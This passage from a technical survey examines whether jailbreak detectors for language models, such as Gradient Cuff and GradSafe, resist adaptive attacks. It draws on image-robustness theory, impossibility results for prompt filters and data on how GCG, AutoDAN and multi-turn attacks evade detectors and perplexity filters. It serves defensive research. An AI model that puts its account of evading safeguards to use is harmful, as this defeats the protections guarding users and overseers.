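In the first four rows, the distortion is roughly inversely proportional to the average slope, as Oberman and Calder observe. Cutting the steepest slope from 32.13 to 4.10 made almost no difference to the distortion. The classifiers in the last two rows break the pattern, since they are harder to attack than the two above them even though their loss is steeper on average. The slope at an image describes only its immediate surroundings, while an attacker has to move farther than that. A detector that measures local slope may therefore miss part of what makes an input robust.

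The median distortion of 0.31 in the detector test matches the fourth row. The match isn't perfect, because the detector's threshold of 2.45 flagged 6 percent of the test images, while the output slope of the fourth-row classifier never exceeded 2.14 on any of them. But 0.31 is more than three times the distortion the ordinary classifier needs, so the detector was almost certainly protecting a classifier with unusually small slopes.

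Smaller slopes could also explain the rise to 0.81. A classifier's outputs have to change between one label and another, so there is a steep zone around the border, and an attacker who wants a low gradient norm has to get past it. Suppose the probability of the wrong label follows an S-shaped (logistic) curve, and the detector flags slopes above a fifth of the classifier's steepest slope. The attacker then has to go 0.07 beyond the border if the steepest slope is 10, and 0.29 beyond it in a smoother classifier whose steepest slope is 2.5.

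Oberman and Calder did not test the detector on an ordinary classifier, so it is unknown how much of the distortion needed for evasion is due to the robust training. If the detector multiplied the required distortion by the same factor on an ordinary classifier, evasion would need a distortion of about 0.24, which is less than an attacker needs against the robustly trained classifier with no detector.

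### Certificates and randomized smoothing

Some classifiers come with a method for proving that no change to an image up to a certain size would alter the label they give it. Rejecting every image for which the proof fails turns such a classifier into a certified detector.

Randomized smoothing is a way to obtain such proofs for large networks. The system adds random noise to many copies of the image, classifies each copy and returns the most common label. Suppose that this label wins a share *p* of all possible noisy copies, with *p* above one half. Then the result stays the same for every change shorter than

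σ × Φ⁻¹(*p*)

where σ is the scale of the noise and Φ⁻¹(*p*) is the number of standard deviations below which a share *p* of a normal distribution lies (2.33 for 0.99). With σ = 0.25, a 99 percent majority protects against changes up to 0.58, and a 60 percent majority only up to 0.06. The proof works because a small change to the image shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies only slightly. The old and new clouds mostly overlap, so the vote can't change much. The system can only estimate *p* from a sample, so the guarantee comes with a small chance of error. Developers also usually have to train the classifier on noisy images, because an ordinary one would not vote consistently.

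*Gradient Cuff* also tests noisy copies of its input, but the same formula would give it almost no protection. With its noise scale of 0.02, even a 99 percent majority would cover only changes of up to about 0.05, and ten copies are too few to establish such a majority. The formula would also cover only changes that move every token's embedding by the same vector, which swapping a token doesn't do.

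### Turning a detector into a classifier

*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) proves that detecting an attacked image is only slightly easier than classifying it correctly, even though the detector doesn't have to work out what the image originally was. Tramèr treats the classifier and its detector as one system that either labels an image or rejects it. The system is robust on an ordinary image at distance ε if it labels that image correctly and, for every altered version within ε, either rejects it or gives the correct label.

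From such a system, he constructs a classifier that never rejects anything:

1. Run the system on the image. If it gives a label, return that label.
2. If it rejects the image, search all images within ε/2 for one that the system accepts.
3. Return the label of the accepted image. If there is none, guess.

Suppose an attacker has moved a photograph of a cat by at most ε/2. The search in step 2 always finds an image, because the original photograph is within ε/2 of the altered one and the system accepts it. Any image the search finds is at most ε/2 from the altered photograph, and so at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from the original. The system is robust at distance ε, so it labels every image it accepts within that distance as a cat. The new classifier is therefore robust at distance ε/2.

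Error-correcting codes work the same way. If a sender transmits 000 for "no" and 111 for "yes", the receiver can detect up to two wrong digits, because neither message turns into the other until all three digits have changed. The receiver can correct only one wrong digit, by choosing the message that matches the other two.

Tramèr also proves the converse. Given a classifier that is robust at distance ε/2, he builds a detector that rejects an image if any other image within ε/2 gets a different label. Suppose an altered image at distance ε from the original passes this test with a wrong label. The point halfway between them is within ε/2 of the altered image, so it must have the same wrong label. But it is also within ε/2 of the original, so the wrong label contradicts the classifier's robustness. The detector's drawback is that it also rejects ordinary images close to a border between labels.

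Neither construction is practical, because searching every image within a given distance would take far too much computation. But both use the original network unchanged and need no extra training data. Tramèr argues that this makes the result informative, because data seems to limit robustness more than computation does. On CIFAR-10, for example, adversarial training already produces classifiers that label every attacked training image correctly but fail on many new ones. He accepts that nobody knows whether extra computation could make up for this.

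### Checking claims of robust detection

The proof gives reviewers a quick test. A claim to detect attacks at distance ε is also a claim to have an inefficient classifier that is robust at ε/2, and they can compare this with the best classifiers that exist. Tramèr did so for 14 published detectors. For those that reported error rates, he calculated

accuracy under attack ≥ 1 − (false positive rate + missed attacks + ordinary classification errors)

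One detector for CIFAR-10 had rates of 20, 19 and 5 percent, which gives at least 56 percent at a distance of 4. The best classifier at a distance of 2 reached 10 percent. On MNIST, the same detector reportedly succeeded at a distance of 8.9, more than the average distance between a digit and the nearest image of a different digit. An attacker allowed to change an image that much could replace one digit with another.

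The claims for 12 of the 14 detectors implied a classifier more robust than any that existed at the time. Five of the 14 are discussed earlier or in this section.

| Detector | Dataset | Limit on the attack | Accuracy the claim implies | Best classifier at half the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | MNIST | distance 4.2 | at least 99% | 72% |
| Asymmetrical adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | distance 1.7 | at least 90% | 66% |
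| Typicality of the last hidden layer | CIFAR-10 | distance 2.7 | at least 43% | 36% |
| Log-odds under noise | CIFAR-10 | 3% per pixel | at least 66% | 79% |
| Noise test and step test | ImageNet | 10% per pixel | at least 7% | 5% |

Most developers had tested only static attacks and never claimed a breakthrough in classification, so their detectors were probably weaker than they appeared. The comparison can show that a claim is implausible, but a claim that passes may still be false. The log-odds test passed, yet it caught none of the images in the attack by Tramèr and colleagues.

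Certified methods are easier to compare because their accuracies are proven. On CIFAR-10, one certified classifier reached 39 percent accuracy with changes of up to 4/255 per pixel and 33 percent with changes of up to 8/255. A certified detector reached 37 percent at 8/255 and 32 percent at 16/255. With the techniques of the time, adding detection therefore let a system withstand changes about twice as large with similar accuracy, as the proof would suggest.

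### What carries over to jailbreaks

Tramèr's proof needs a measure of distance for which a detour is never shorter than the direct route. Text has such measures, including the minimum number of tokens to insert, delete or replace to turn one prompt into another. The proof also assumes that everything near an ordinary input has the same correct label, which suits images better than text. Replacing one word can turn a harmless question about getting rid of a wasp into a harmful one about getting rid of a witness. A jailbreak can also ask for the same thing as a plain request without sharing any tokens with it, so no limit on the number of changes separates attacks from legitimate prompts.

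The labels are also less exact. Researchers can check whether a classifier has mistaken a cat for a truck, but they disagree about whether a reply is harmful, and the success rates that Hu and colleagues measured on Vicuna depended heavily on the judging method. Reviewers therefore can't compare a jailbreak detector with a benchmark as precisely as Tramèr compared image detectors.

For jailbreaks, however, a simpler argument leads to a similar conclusion. Refusing is the correct response to a jailbreak, so a chatbot that blocks one has done its job, whereas an image classifier that rejects an attacked photograph of a cat still hasn't identified the cat. Combining a model with a detector that catches every jailbreak therefore produces a system that refuses every jailbreak, without any search and without halving any distance. This means that building a robust detector is at least as hard as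 building a system that robustly refuses. Conversely, a model that reliably refuses jailbreaks is itself a detector.

This argument supports a weaker claim than "only a robust model makes a robust detector". The combined system has to be robust, but the protected model doesn't, because a separately trained detector could supply the robustness. *Gradient Cuff* has no separately trained detector, so any resistance to adaptive attacks has to come from its fixed calculation or from the model. The argument also suggests a version of Tramèr's test, in which reviewers are as sceptical of a detector said to stop nearly all adaptive jailbreaks as they would be of a chatbot said to refuse nearly all of them, because the first claim implies that such a chatbot is possible.

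### The intractability of prompt filtering

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, prove a limit on prompt filters that does not depend on distance. They consider a filter that screens prompts for a powerful language model but runs much faster than the model and lacks full access to the model's weights when in use. For some models, no such filter can block harmful prompts without also blocking harmless ones, even if the developer can query the model while training the filter.

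The proof uses time-lock puzzles, which are quick to create but take a long, fixed amount of computation to solve. One design requires the solver to square a number over and over, with each step depending on the last, so that extra processors don't help. The construction has three parts:

1. The attacker locks a harmful instruction inside a puzzle.
2. The attacker writes an innocent-looking prompt whose word choices encode the puzzle. A program that generates ordinary prompts makes many random choices between suitable words, and the attacker lets the puzzle determine those choices instead.
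3. The model recovers the puzzle from the wording, solves it and follows the instruction. The filter can't solve the puzzle in the time it has, and without the solution it can't tell the prompt from an ordinary one.

The result assumes that secure time-lock puzzles exist, and it shows only that some models have this weakness. Ball and colleagues accept that the model in their proof may behave in a contrived way, since it has to look for hidden puzzles and obey them. They reply that attacks in computer security that once seemed artificial have later caused real damage. The underlying imbalance is real, since a Base64 jailbreak already works in a similar way when the model can decode the text and a simple filter can't.

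A detector that uses the protected model breaks both assumptions about the filter. *Gradient Cuff* is far slower than the model because it samples up to 110 replies per prompt. If the model solves a hidden puzzle, it does so while the detector is measuring it. *GradSafe* uses the model's gradients, which requires access to the weights. Ball and colleagues also prove versions of the theorem for much slower filters, but those versions require the model to share a secret with the attacker or hold a private key. A detector with full access to the weights could in principle read either one.

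The theorem therefore does not rule out geometry-based detectors. If anything, it supports using them over separate filters, since Ball and colleagues conclude that safety requires access to the model's internals. But a geometry-based detector could still miss the prompts used in the proof. If the model follows the hidden instruction without noise, but noise in the embeddings garbles the encoding, the model would probably answer the innocent surface text instead. *Gradient Cuff* counts any reply without a refusal phrase as compliance, so it would record no change in refusal loss and pass the prompt.

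Ball and colleagues raise another difficulty for powerful filters. If a filter is as capable as the model, its developers have to make sure that it judges prompts correctly. A detector that uses the protected model relies on that model's judgment, as the results on static attacks show. *GradSafe* did much worse with a version of Llama 2 that had no safety training, and the sampling step of *Gradient Cuff* caught far fewer attacks on Vicuna than on Llama 2. Its noise step made up much of that difference, but it too can only detect refusals the model has learned to give.

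## Does a successful jailbreak need unusual loss geometry?

The steep refusal loss around known jailbreaks may be necessary for a jailbreak to work, or it may be a by-product of how current attack programs search. The published evidence leans towards a by-product, at least for fluent jailbreaks, but no experiment has directly compared the two explanations.

The refusal loss is steep where the model is about as likely to comply as to refuse. Suppose the probability *p* of compliance follows an S-shaped (logistic) curve as some internal score rises. The slope is then *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.25 when the model complies half the time and about 0.01 when it complies 99 percent of the time. Steepness therefore suggests that the model is close to refusing, and harmful content alone doesn't produce it. A model without safety training would answer a harmful request and all its noisy copies, so the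 loss around that request would be flat. The disagreement is about whether a jailbreak can make a safety-trained model comply as reliably.

### Why a jailbreak might have to be fragile

Lin, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Re-Triggering Safeguards within LLMs for Jailbreak Detection*, call jailbreaks "inherently fragile". They reason that attack programs need many rounds of refinement to find a jailbreak, so the successful prompts must occupy small, isolated regions among the failed ones. The programs also start from a plainly harmful request that the model refuses, so disturbing a jailbreak should make the model refuse again, while a harmless prompt has no earlier refusal to return to.

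The first part of this argument is weak, because something can be rare without being small. Land is rare in the Pacific, but the middle of a large island there is still far from the sea. The second part is stronger, because noise that damages the disguise more than the harmful request would make the model refuse again.

There is strong evidence that GCG attacks are fragile. *SmoothLLM* (2023), which introduced the defence of that name, reports that changing only 10 percent of a GCG suffix, by inserting random characters or overwriting a stretch of it, cut the attack's success rate below 1 percent.

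Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025), in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, offer a likely reason. They studied GCG suffixes mainly on Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. Language models use attention to pass information from one token to another. When the researchers blocked attention from the suffix to the few formatting tokens just before the reply, nearly all successful jailbreaks failed. GCG suffixes contributed over 1.5 times as much to those tokens as other kinds of suffix did, including a handwritten jailbreak, and the harmful request contributed almost nothing.

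An attack that relies so heavily on one short string should break easily when the string changes. It is also easy to suppress. When Ben-Tov and colleagues weakened the strongest 1 percent of attention links from the user's text to the formatting tokens, GCG's success on Gemma fell from 60 to 9 percent, while scores on two general tests fell by about two points or less. This explains why GCG prompts are fragile, but it doesn't show that other jailbreaks have to work the same way.

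### Noise that restores the refusal

Lin and colleagues tested jailbreaks from five attack methods, including fluent ones. They added noise to one number in a token's embedding and varied the noise's strength from −30 to 30 in steps of 0.05, which gives about 1,200 noisy versions of a prompt. They report that the model refused at least one noisy version of every jailbreak but none of any harmless prompt. Adding noise to the last token worked best.

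Jailbreaks do differ from harmless prompts in this way, but *Gradient Cuff* measures steepness, which is a different property. A prompt counts as fragile here if even one of its 1,200 versions is refused. If 1 percent of random noisy copies were refused, a detector that drew ten copies would get no refusals 90 percent of the time.

The noise that restored refusals was sometimes large. Lin and colleagues found that the vocabulary token closest to the altered embedding was often no longer the original one, and about 90 percent of the replacements were one of three tokens. Much of the successful noise was therefore more like replacing the last word than slightly changing it. Strengths that restored the refusal also alternated with strengths that did nothing, whereas the researchers had expected weak noise to do nothing and moderate noise to restore it. The distance to the nearest refusal is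 therefore a poor guide to how the model responds elsewhere nearby.

Their detector runs a shorter version of this search and flags a prompt if it finds a refusal. They measured detection only on prompts that had already jailbroken the model, so the model's ordinary refusals don't inflate the rates. The detector caught at least 99 percent of GCG prompts and 87 to 100 percent of prompts from PAIR, in which a second language model keeps rewriting the request until an evaluator judges the attack successful. Against AutoDAN-Turbo, which combines many persuasion strategies in fluent text, the rates were 65 percent on Vicuna 13B, 68 percent on Llama 2 and 52 percent on Qwen 2.5. The detector flagged at most 2 percent of harmless prompts.

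So between a third and a half of AutoDAN-Turbo's successful jailbreaks survived a search designed to make them fail. An exhaustive scan might have found a refusal near these too, but it takes about an hour of GPU time per prompt, which is too slow to be much use to an operator.

Lin and colleagues then ran PAIR and AutoDAN-Turbo against models with the detector attached, so that the attacks could adapt to it. AutoDAN-Turbo's success rate rose from 26 to 33 percent on Vicuna, from 10 to 17 percent on Llama 2 and from 29 to 30 percent on Qwen. PAIR never exceeded 4 percent. The small increases suggest that these two attacks don't easily find more stable jailbreaks. But both rewrite prompts and observe the result, and neither was designed to prefer prompts whose noisy copies also succeed, so an attack that measured stability directly could do considerably better.

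### Why fragility might come from the search

A program that stops at its first success, as PAIR does, is likely to stop at a prompt that only barely avoids refusal. GCG can run for longer, but its loss depends only on the model's reply to the exact prompt, so a jailbreak that still works after small changes to the prompt scores no better than one that doesn't.

A simplified example shows how much a little extra distance from the refusal threshold could matter. Suppose the language model complies when an internal score is above 0, and noise shifts that score randomly with a standard deviation of 1. On Llama 2, a prompt passes *Gradient Cuff*'s noise step if noise changes the response from compliance to refusal for no more than about one of the prompt's ten copies.

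| Score of the jailbreak | Noisy copies that the model refuses | Chance of passing the noise step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 42% | 4% |
| 1 | 16% | 51% |
| 2 | 2% | 98% |

All three prompts jailbreak the model without added noise. An attacker who stopped increasing the noise at 0.2 would conclude that jailbreaks are fragile, but continuing to 2 would reverse that conclusion.

Image attacks behave similarly. In *The Uncanny Valley*, Walter, Adilova and colleagues (2024) tracked the loss around an image as an attack altered it, measuring flatness with respect to one layer's weights. The loss became sharper until the label changed. When the attack continued, the image reached a flat region where the label was still wrong. They saw a similar tendency in language models, but the attacks rarely reached a truly flat region, which they attributed to text being discrete and the attacks being weak. In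 their later paper on flatness and robustness, Walter and colleagues describe flat regions where an image classifier is confidently wrong.

Some attackers look for flat regions on purpose. They want an image made on one model to fool other models that they can't inspect. Ge, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Boosting Adversarial Transferability by Achieving Flat Local Maxima*, look for an altered image *x*, within a limit on pixel changes, that will

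maximize over *x*: loss(*x*) − λ × steepest slope of the loss near *x*

The loss here is for the correct label, so a high loss means the model is confidently wrong. Ge and colleagues average the gradients at two neighbouring points instead of calculating curvature. An attacker facing a gradient-norm detector could also try this shortcut. In a first test, a simple version of the slope penalty raised the average success of two standard attacks on seven other models by 5.3 and 7.2 percentage points.

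*GNP Attack* (2023) uses a similar penalty and explains why it helps. The borders between classes differ slightly from model to model, so an image on a sharp peak of the loss may not fool another model, while an image on a broad plateau probably still will. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability with Low-Cost Optimization via Maximin Expected Flatness* (2024) reviews a related attack that maximizes the lowest loss in a small neighbourhood of the image, so that every nearby point fools the classifier.

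In these experiments, flatter attacks were more successful on other models, whereas a detector needs them to be less successful. The result doesn't settle the question for text, where nobody has shown that such flat attacks exist for every harmful request.

The nearest results for text are about suffixes that work on many requests. Ben-Tov and colleagues optimized 1,200 suffixes for Gemma, each on a single request, and tried them on 741 requests. Most worked on more than 2 percent of the requests, and the strongest worked on 20 to 60 percent. Such a suffix can still work when the entire request is replaced, even if changing a few of the suffix's own characters would break it. When they also rewarded attention from the suffix to the formatting tokens, the average share of requests jailbroken rose from 11 to 21 percent on Gemma, from 2 to 9 percent on Llama 3.1 and from 35 to 39 percent on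 Qwen 2.5, without extra computation.

Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, generated 10,000 GCG suffixes for each of four models. They calculated each model's refusal direction, the average hidden state for harmful prompts minus the average for harmless ones. Suffixes that pushed the hidden state further against this direction tended to work on more requests. Suffixes made on Llama 3.2, which is harder to jailbreak, also worked better on Qwen than suffixes made on Qwen worked on Llama. Both findings suggest that some jailbreaks lie well past the edge of refusal and that an attacker can select suffixes that go further past it. However, these are measurements of hidden states, and a suffix that works on many requests need not have a flat refusal loss around it.

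### Detection rates by type of attack

On Vicuna-7B, *Gradient Cuff* catches some kinds of successful jailbreaks more often than others. If success required a steep refusal loss, it should catch them all about equally often. The table compares GCG's gibberish suffixes with three attacks that produce fluent prompts: PAIR, TAP (which searches a tree of rewrites) and AutoDAN (which generates prompts with a genetic algorithm). The last column is for SmoothLLM with 20 percent of the characters changed.

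| Attack | *Gradient Cuff*, 3.4% false positives | *Gradient Cuff*, 2.6% false positives | SmoothLLM, no false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 0.892 | 0.866 | 0.556 |
| PAIR | 0.694 | 0.596 | 0.248 |
| TAP | 0.570 | 0.540 | 0.430 |
| AutoDAN | 0.492 | 0.240 | 0.000 |

The two settings of *Gradient Cuff* differ only slightly in false positives, but the higher threshold halves the detection of AutoDAN prompts and barely affects GCG. About a quarter of the AutoDAN prompts must therefore have gradient norms just above the lower threshold. A prompt can reach that level if half the replies to just one noisy copy change, so the noise evidently has little effect on many of these prompts. On Llama 2, which refuses more readily, detection rates were higher and closer together, at 0.988 for GCG, 0.770 for PAIR, 0.950 for TAP and 0.842 for AutoDAN.

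One likely reason for the gap on Vicuna is that a fluent jailbreak, such as a role-play, works through its meaning, which survives small changes to its embeddings, while a GCG suffix depends on an exact string. This fits the view that steepness is a by-product of the kind of search GCG uses.

Some of the missed prompts may not be jailbreaks, though. A program that rewrites a request can soften it until the model gives a harmless answer, and Hu and colleagues counted any reply without a refusal phrase as a success. A detector is right to let such a prompt through. Fluency also can't fully explain the misses, since Lin and colleagues caught every PAIR prompt on Vicuna 13B by searching for the right noise instead of drawing it at random.

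Two other attacks in the same tests, however, suggest that a jailbreak can be fragile even if no search produced it. Translating a request or encoding it in Base64 involves no optimizer that could stop near an edge, yet *Gradient Cuff* caught 81.1% of the translated prompts and all the Base64 prompts on Vicuna. But these rates count Vicuna's own refusals as detections, so an attack that rarely works also gets a high detection rate. Rates for confirmed jailbreaks alone would be much more informative.

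### Jailbreaks that people write

People who write jailbreaks by hand don't follow gradients, and the prompts that circulate tend to be those that worked for many users. In *Breaking the Assumptions*, Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026) collected 100 fluent jailbreaks from more than 40 public sources, mostly role-plays, invented personas and hypothetical scenarios. They tested the prompts on six open models with 14 to 35 billion parameters. Four models refused all 100. Phi-4 answered 24 and Granite 4.1 answered 56, so the average success rate across the six models was 13.3 percent.

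With SmoothLLM, which changed 10 percent of the characters in ten copies of each prompt and took a majority vote, the average attack success rate rose slightly, to 15.2 percent. It rose from 24 to 38 percent on Phi-4 and fell from 56 to 49 percent on Granite. A defence that reworded each prompt seven times did no better, with an average of 16.0 percent. The only disturbance with a large effect was having the model mask 30 percent of the words and fill them in again. Success on Granite then fell by half, to 28 percent, but on Phi-4 it rose to 36 percent.

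Pratap and colleagues conclude that such prompts have no fragile part for noise to destroy. The results support this for character changes and rewording, but a majority vote is a coarse measure of stability. A jailbreak that the model refused in three of ten copies would still count as successful under the vote, although the same number of refusals would exceed *Gradient Cuff*'s threshold on either of its main models. The audit tested no detector based on loss geometry, so some of these prompts could still have an unusually steep refusal loss.

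Jailbreaks spread over several messages are even harder to reconcile with the claim that a successful jailbreak needs unusual loss geometry. The attacker divides a harmful goal into questions that each look innocent. Pratap and colleagues ran 1,000 four-turn conversations on each model, with a monitor that read the conversation after every turn. On average, 42.1 percent succeeded, including some on each of the four models that had refused every single-turn prompt. The monitor did not flag 87.9 percent of the successful conversations. If no message contains a request that the model would refuse, adding noise cannot restore a refusal, and the refusal loss could be as flat as it is for an ordinary chat. Researchers would have to measure the loss in such conversations to confirm this prediction.

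### Detectors that use the weights

Detectors that use the weights don't need a steep refusal loss, so a flat jailbreak could still give itself away to them. *GradSafe* compares the direction of a gradient with the direction for known unsafe prompts. The gradient of the loss on the reply "Sure" is

gradient = sum over all other tokens *k* of *p*ₖ × (*g*ₖ − *g*(Sure))

where *p*ₖ is the probability of token *k* as the first word of the reply, and *g*ₖ shows how the weights affect that token's score. The likeliest alternatives to "Sure" therefore have the most influence on the direction.

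Suppose a jailbreak raises the probability of "Sure" to 0.98. If a refusal word has probability 0.015 and all other words together have 0.005, the refusal word supplies three quarters of the weight in the sum. The gradient may then resemble that of an unsafe prompt, even though the loss is only 0.02. If the refusal word has a probability of just 0.001, its share drops to 5 percent and the resemblance could disappear. The resemblance would depend largely on whether refusal is still the model's second choice. The vectors *g*ₖ also vary from prompt to prompt, so the calculation shows what is possible but doesn't predict detection rates.

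Keenan and colleagues' functional attribution method compares an input's losses with those of trusted inputs, so it could miss a jailbreak that the model answers in its usual way. This is plausible given the refusal-direction results, in which successful suffixes push the hidden state away from the average for harmful prompts and towards the average for harmless ones.

GCG suffixes might still stand out, because they dominate the model's attention unusually strongly. Changing the weights that carry this attention could affect the jailbreak without affecting the trusted inputs much. The handwritten jailbreak that Ben-Tov and colleagues tested dominated attention less, so a detector that succeeded on GCG for this reason might miss handwritten ones.

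### An experiment that would decide the matter

Researchers could separate the two explanations by measuring how often the model refuses noisy copies of jailbreaks from many sources. These would include prompts that people wrote, multi-turn conversations, and GCG prompts saved both at the first success and after much more searching. Some of the GCG searches would also reward compliance on noisy copies. Researchers would keep only jailbreaks whose answers a careful judge confirms to be harmful. For comparison, they would apply the same noise to harmless prompts in the same style, such as innocent role-plays.

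If a jailbreak needs a steep loss to succeed, the share of refused copies should stay well above the level for harmless prompts however long the search runs, and attempts to lower it should make the answers less harmful. If steepness is only a by-product, a longer search should lower the share while the answers stay harmful. Hu and colleagues partly tested this with an adaptive version of GCG that optimized over noisy copies. It lowered the gradient norms, but at least three quarters of the prompts remained above the detector's threshold.

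A large set of confirmed jailbreaks as stable as harmless prompts would show that a successful jailbreak doesn't need unusual loss geometry. Failing to find such a set would prove less, because the search might have been poor. Researchers could reduce that doubt by letting the attacker set the embeddings to any values instead of choosing tokens, which makes the search much easier. If even this attacker found no stable jailbreaks, that would be strong evidence that jailbreaks need unusual geometry. If the attacker found many but no text could reproduce them, the detector's protection would come from the limits of the vocabulary.

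## Does discrete text protect the detector?

An attacker can make a pixel slightly brighter but has to replace a token with a different one. The attacks that beat image detectors relied on continuous changes, so they don't carry over directly to text. Their success may therefore overstate the danger to jailbreak detectors. That depends on whether any prompts both jailbreak the model and evade the detector. If such prompts exist but are hard to find, better search methods will gradually reduce the protection that discrete text provides.

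### How whole tokens hinder the search

GCG uses the gradient to shortlist promising token swaps. Xiao, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Breadth Beats Depth*, describe this as a first-order approximation, which in terms of embeddings is

predicted change in loss = gradient · (new embedding − old embedding)

The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up the results. The estimate ignores curvature. If a swap moves the embedding a distance *d* in a direction with slope *s* and curvature *c*, a better estimate is

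change in loss ≈ *s* × *d* + ½ × *c* × *d*²

Suppose the loss has a slope of −2 and a curvature of 6. A step of 0.1 changes the loss by −0.2 + 0.03 = −0.17, close to the −0.2 that the gradient predicts. A step of 1 changes it by −2 + 3 = +1, although the gradient predicts a fall of 2. An attacker can take the small step in an image, but in text the nearest alternative token may be at least 1 away. The error grows with curvature, so the gradient is probably least reliable around the prompts that a geometry-based detector flags, where the loss curves sharply.

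Instead of swapping tokens from the start, some attacks first optimize the embeddings as unconstrained numbers and then convert the result into real tokens. Limbach, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) point out in *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful* that this conversion makes the attacks less effective, because the chosen tokens don't have quite the same effect as the numbers they replace.

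A penalty on the gradient norm adds a further difficulty. If *g* is the gradient of a loss with respect to the embeddings and *H* is the matrix of its curvatures, then

gradient of ‖*g*‖² = 2*Hg*

A 50-token prompt on Llama 2 7B has 204,800 embedding numbers, so *H* has about 42 billion entries. But the attacker needs only the product *Hg* and can estimate it from the gradients at two nearby points, a shortcut like the one Ge and colleagues used for images. This roughly doubles the computation, which is manageable, but the estimate again predicts only the effect of small moves. *GradSafe* creates a similar problem because an attacker has to differentiate its weight gradient again to learn how the prompt affects the score.

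*Gradient Cuff* has no exact gradient for an attacker to follow, because randomly sampling each reply token breaks the chain of derivatives from the reply back to the prompt. An attacker could instead run the whole detector on every candidate prompt. At up to 110 replies per candidate, a GCG search with 256,000 candidates would need up to about 28 million replies to produce one jailbreak. Replacing the sampled replies with the model's probability of beginning a refusal would reduce this to 11 short runs per candidate, one for the prompt and ten for its noisy copies. That is still 11 times the computation of plain GCG, but the attacker could avoid much of it by checking only candidates that already have a low jailbreak loss.

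None of these obstacles stops the search. GCG uses the gradient to shortlist candidates, then measures the true loss of each one. An attacker can also measure the detector's score at that step, without differentiating it. A misleading gradient produces a worse shortlist, so the attacker has to try more candidates.

### Solutions that the search misses

Llama 2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, which allows about 10⁹⁰ different suffixes of 20 tokens. If only one in 10⁶⁰ of them jailbroke the model and passed the detector, there would still be 10³⁰ such suffixes, and 256,000 random guesses would almost certainly miss them all. A failed search is therefore weak evidence that no such suffix exists, though this arithmetic doesn't show that any do.

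Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023), in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, measured how often text optimizers miss solutions that exist. Using GPT-2, an early and fairly small language model, they placed as many as a million token sequences in front of a passage from Wikipedia and recorded which token the model produced next. They chose outputs that appeared only about once in a million trials as test cases, because brute force had found a sequence that produced each one. Two leading optimizers of the time then searched for any sequence with the same effect. One solved 11 percent of the cases and the other 3 percent. With ten times as many tokens to work with, their success rates rose to 31 and 10 percent.

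The same researchers attacked chatbots that accept images. These systems convert an image into embeddings that the language model receives alongside the text, so an attacker can adjust the pixels continuously. The attack made every system they tested produce the chosen toxic text every time. The language models inside were therefore easy to manipulate through their embeddings, even though text attacks on Vicuna had succeeded at most 8 percent of the time. An image can produce embeddings that match no text, so this result didn't prove that equally effective text prompts existed. Carlini and colleagues conjectured that a better text optimizer would find some. About a month later, Zou and colleagues published GCG, which succeeded 99 times out of 100 on Vicuna. The two tests of text attacks used different tasks, but that alone can't explain an increase from at most 8 percent to 99 percent.

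### The precedent of perplexity filters

Perplexity filters looked strong at first, and attackers later targeted them. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is under a language model. It is the exponential of the average negative log probability per token, so a text whose tokens each have a probability of 0.1 has a perplexity of 10, and lowering each probability to 0.001 raises the perplexity to 1,000. GCG suffixes are gibberish, so their perplexity is very high.

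Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, tested two filters. One scored each prompt by the average improbability of its tokens, and the other by its most improbable stretch of ten tokens. The researchers set each threshold so that every plain harmful request in a standard collection passed. At most 1 percent of GCG prompts passed on any of five models.

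They then added perplexity to GCG's objective. With a weight of 0.1 on perplexity, nearly all the prompts passed the whole-prompt filter, but only about a fifth passed the windowed one. With larger weights, the suffix no longer helped the attacker. Shorter suffixes changed the balance between passing the filter and attacking successfully, as the table shows for the weight of 0.1. The last column is the product of the other two rates, which estimates the evasion success rate.

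| Suffix length | Attack success | Passed the windowed filter | Estimated evasion success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 tokens | 34% | 27% | 9% |
| 10 tokens | 52% | 32% | 17% |
| 20 tokens | 32% | 17% | 5% |

The attack succeeded less often with 20 tokens than with 10, although a longer suffix offers far more possibilities. By Athalye and colleagues' criteria for image attacks, this is a sign of a failing search. Another defence in the same study had a second model paraphrase each prompt, which cut GCG's success on Vicuna from 79 to 5 percent. But when Jain and colleagues had access to the paraphrasing model, they used the same optimizer to make it reproduce a ten-token adversarial string exactly. The optimizer could control a model's output despite the discreteness of text, but it struggled to optimize two objectives at once.

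They concluded that a defence might be useful if it further increased the computation an attack needed, since text attacks already took 100,000 to a million times as much as image attacks. They left open whether text optimizers would improve, and noted that a large improvement would put language models in much the same position as image classifiers.

Two years later, *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues, 2025) showed that much of the difficulty had come from the optimizer. The paper's filter calculates perplexity from how often pairs of successive tokens occur in a trillion tokens of ordinary text. Instead of using a weighted sum, the search considers only swaps that pass the filter and chooses among them by jailbreak loss. The most successful attack used no gradients. It placed the request in a handwritten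 template, made random changes to a suffix, and kept a change only if it lowered the loss and passed the filter. Averaged over ten models, its success rate was 0.89 without the filter and 0.82 with it. The success rate of the adapted version of GCG fell from 0.28 to 0.24. Three attacks designed to write fluent text averaged between 0.10 and 0.19 under the same filter, so adapting a strong attack worked better than starting from a fluent one.

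Boreiko and colleagues also tested the 2023 study's windowed filter, which uses the protected model's own probabilities, on 50 requests to Llama 2 7B.

| Filter | Attack success | Computation relative to no filter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 1 |
| Pairs of tokens | 0.62 | 1.5 |
| Windowed, protected model's probabilities | 0.62 | 6.8 |

The attack was equally successful against both filters but needed over four times as much computation against the second. Boreiko and colleagues argue that this extra computation had created a false sense of robustness, because a researcher with a fixed amount of computation would run out before finding the jailbreaks. The argument applies more strongly to *Gradient Cuff*, which takes far more computation per candidate.

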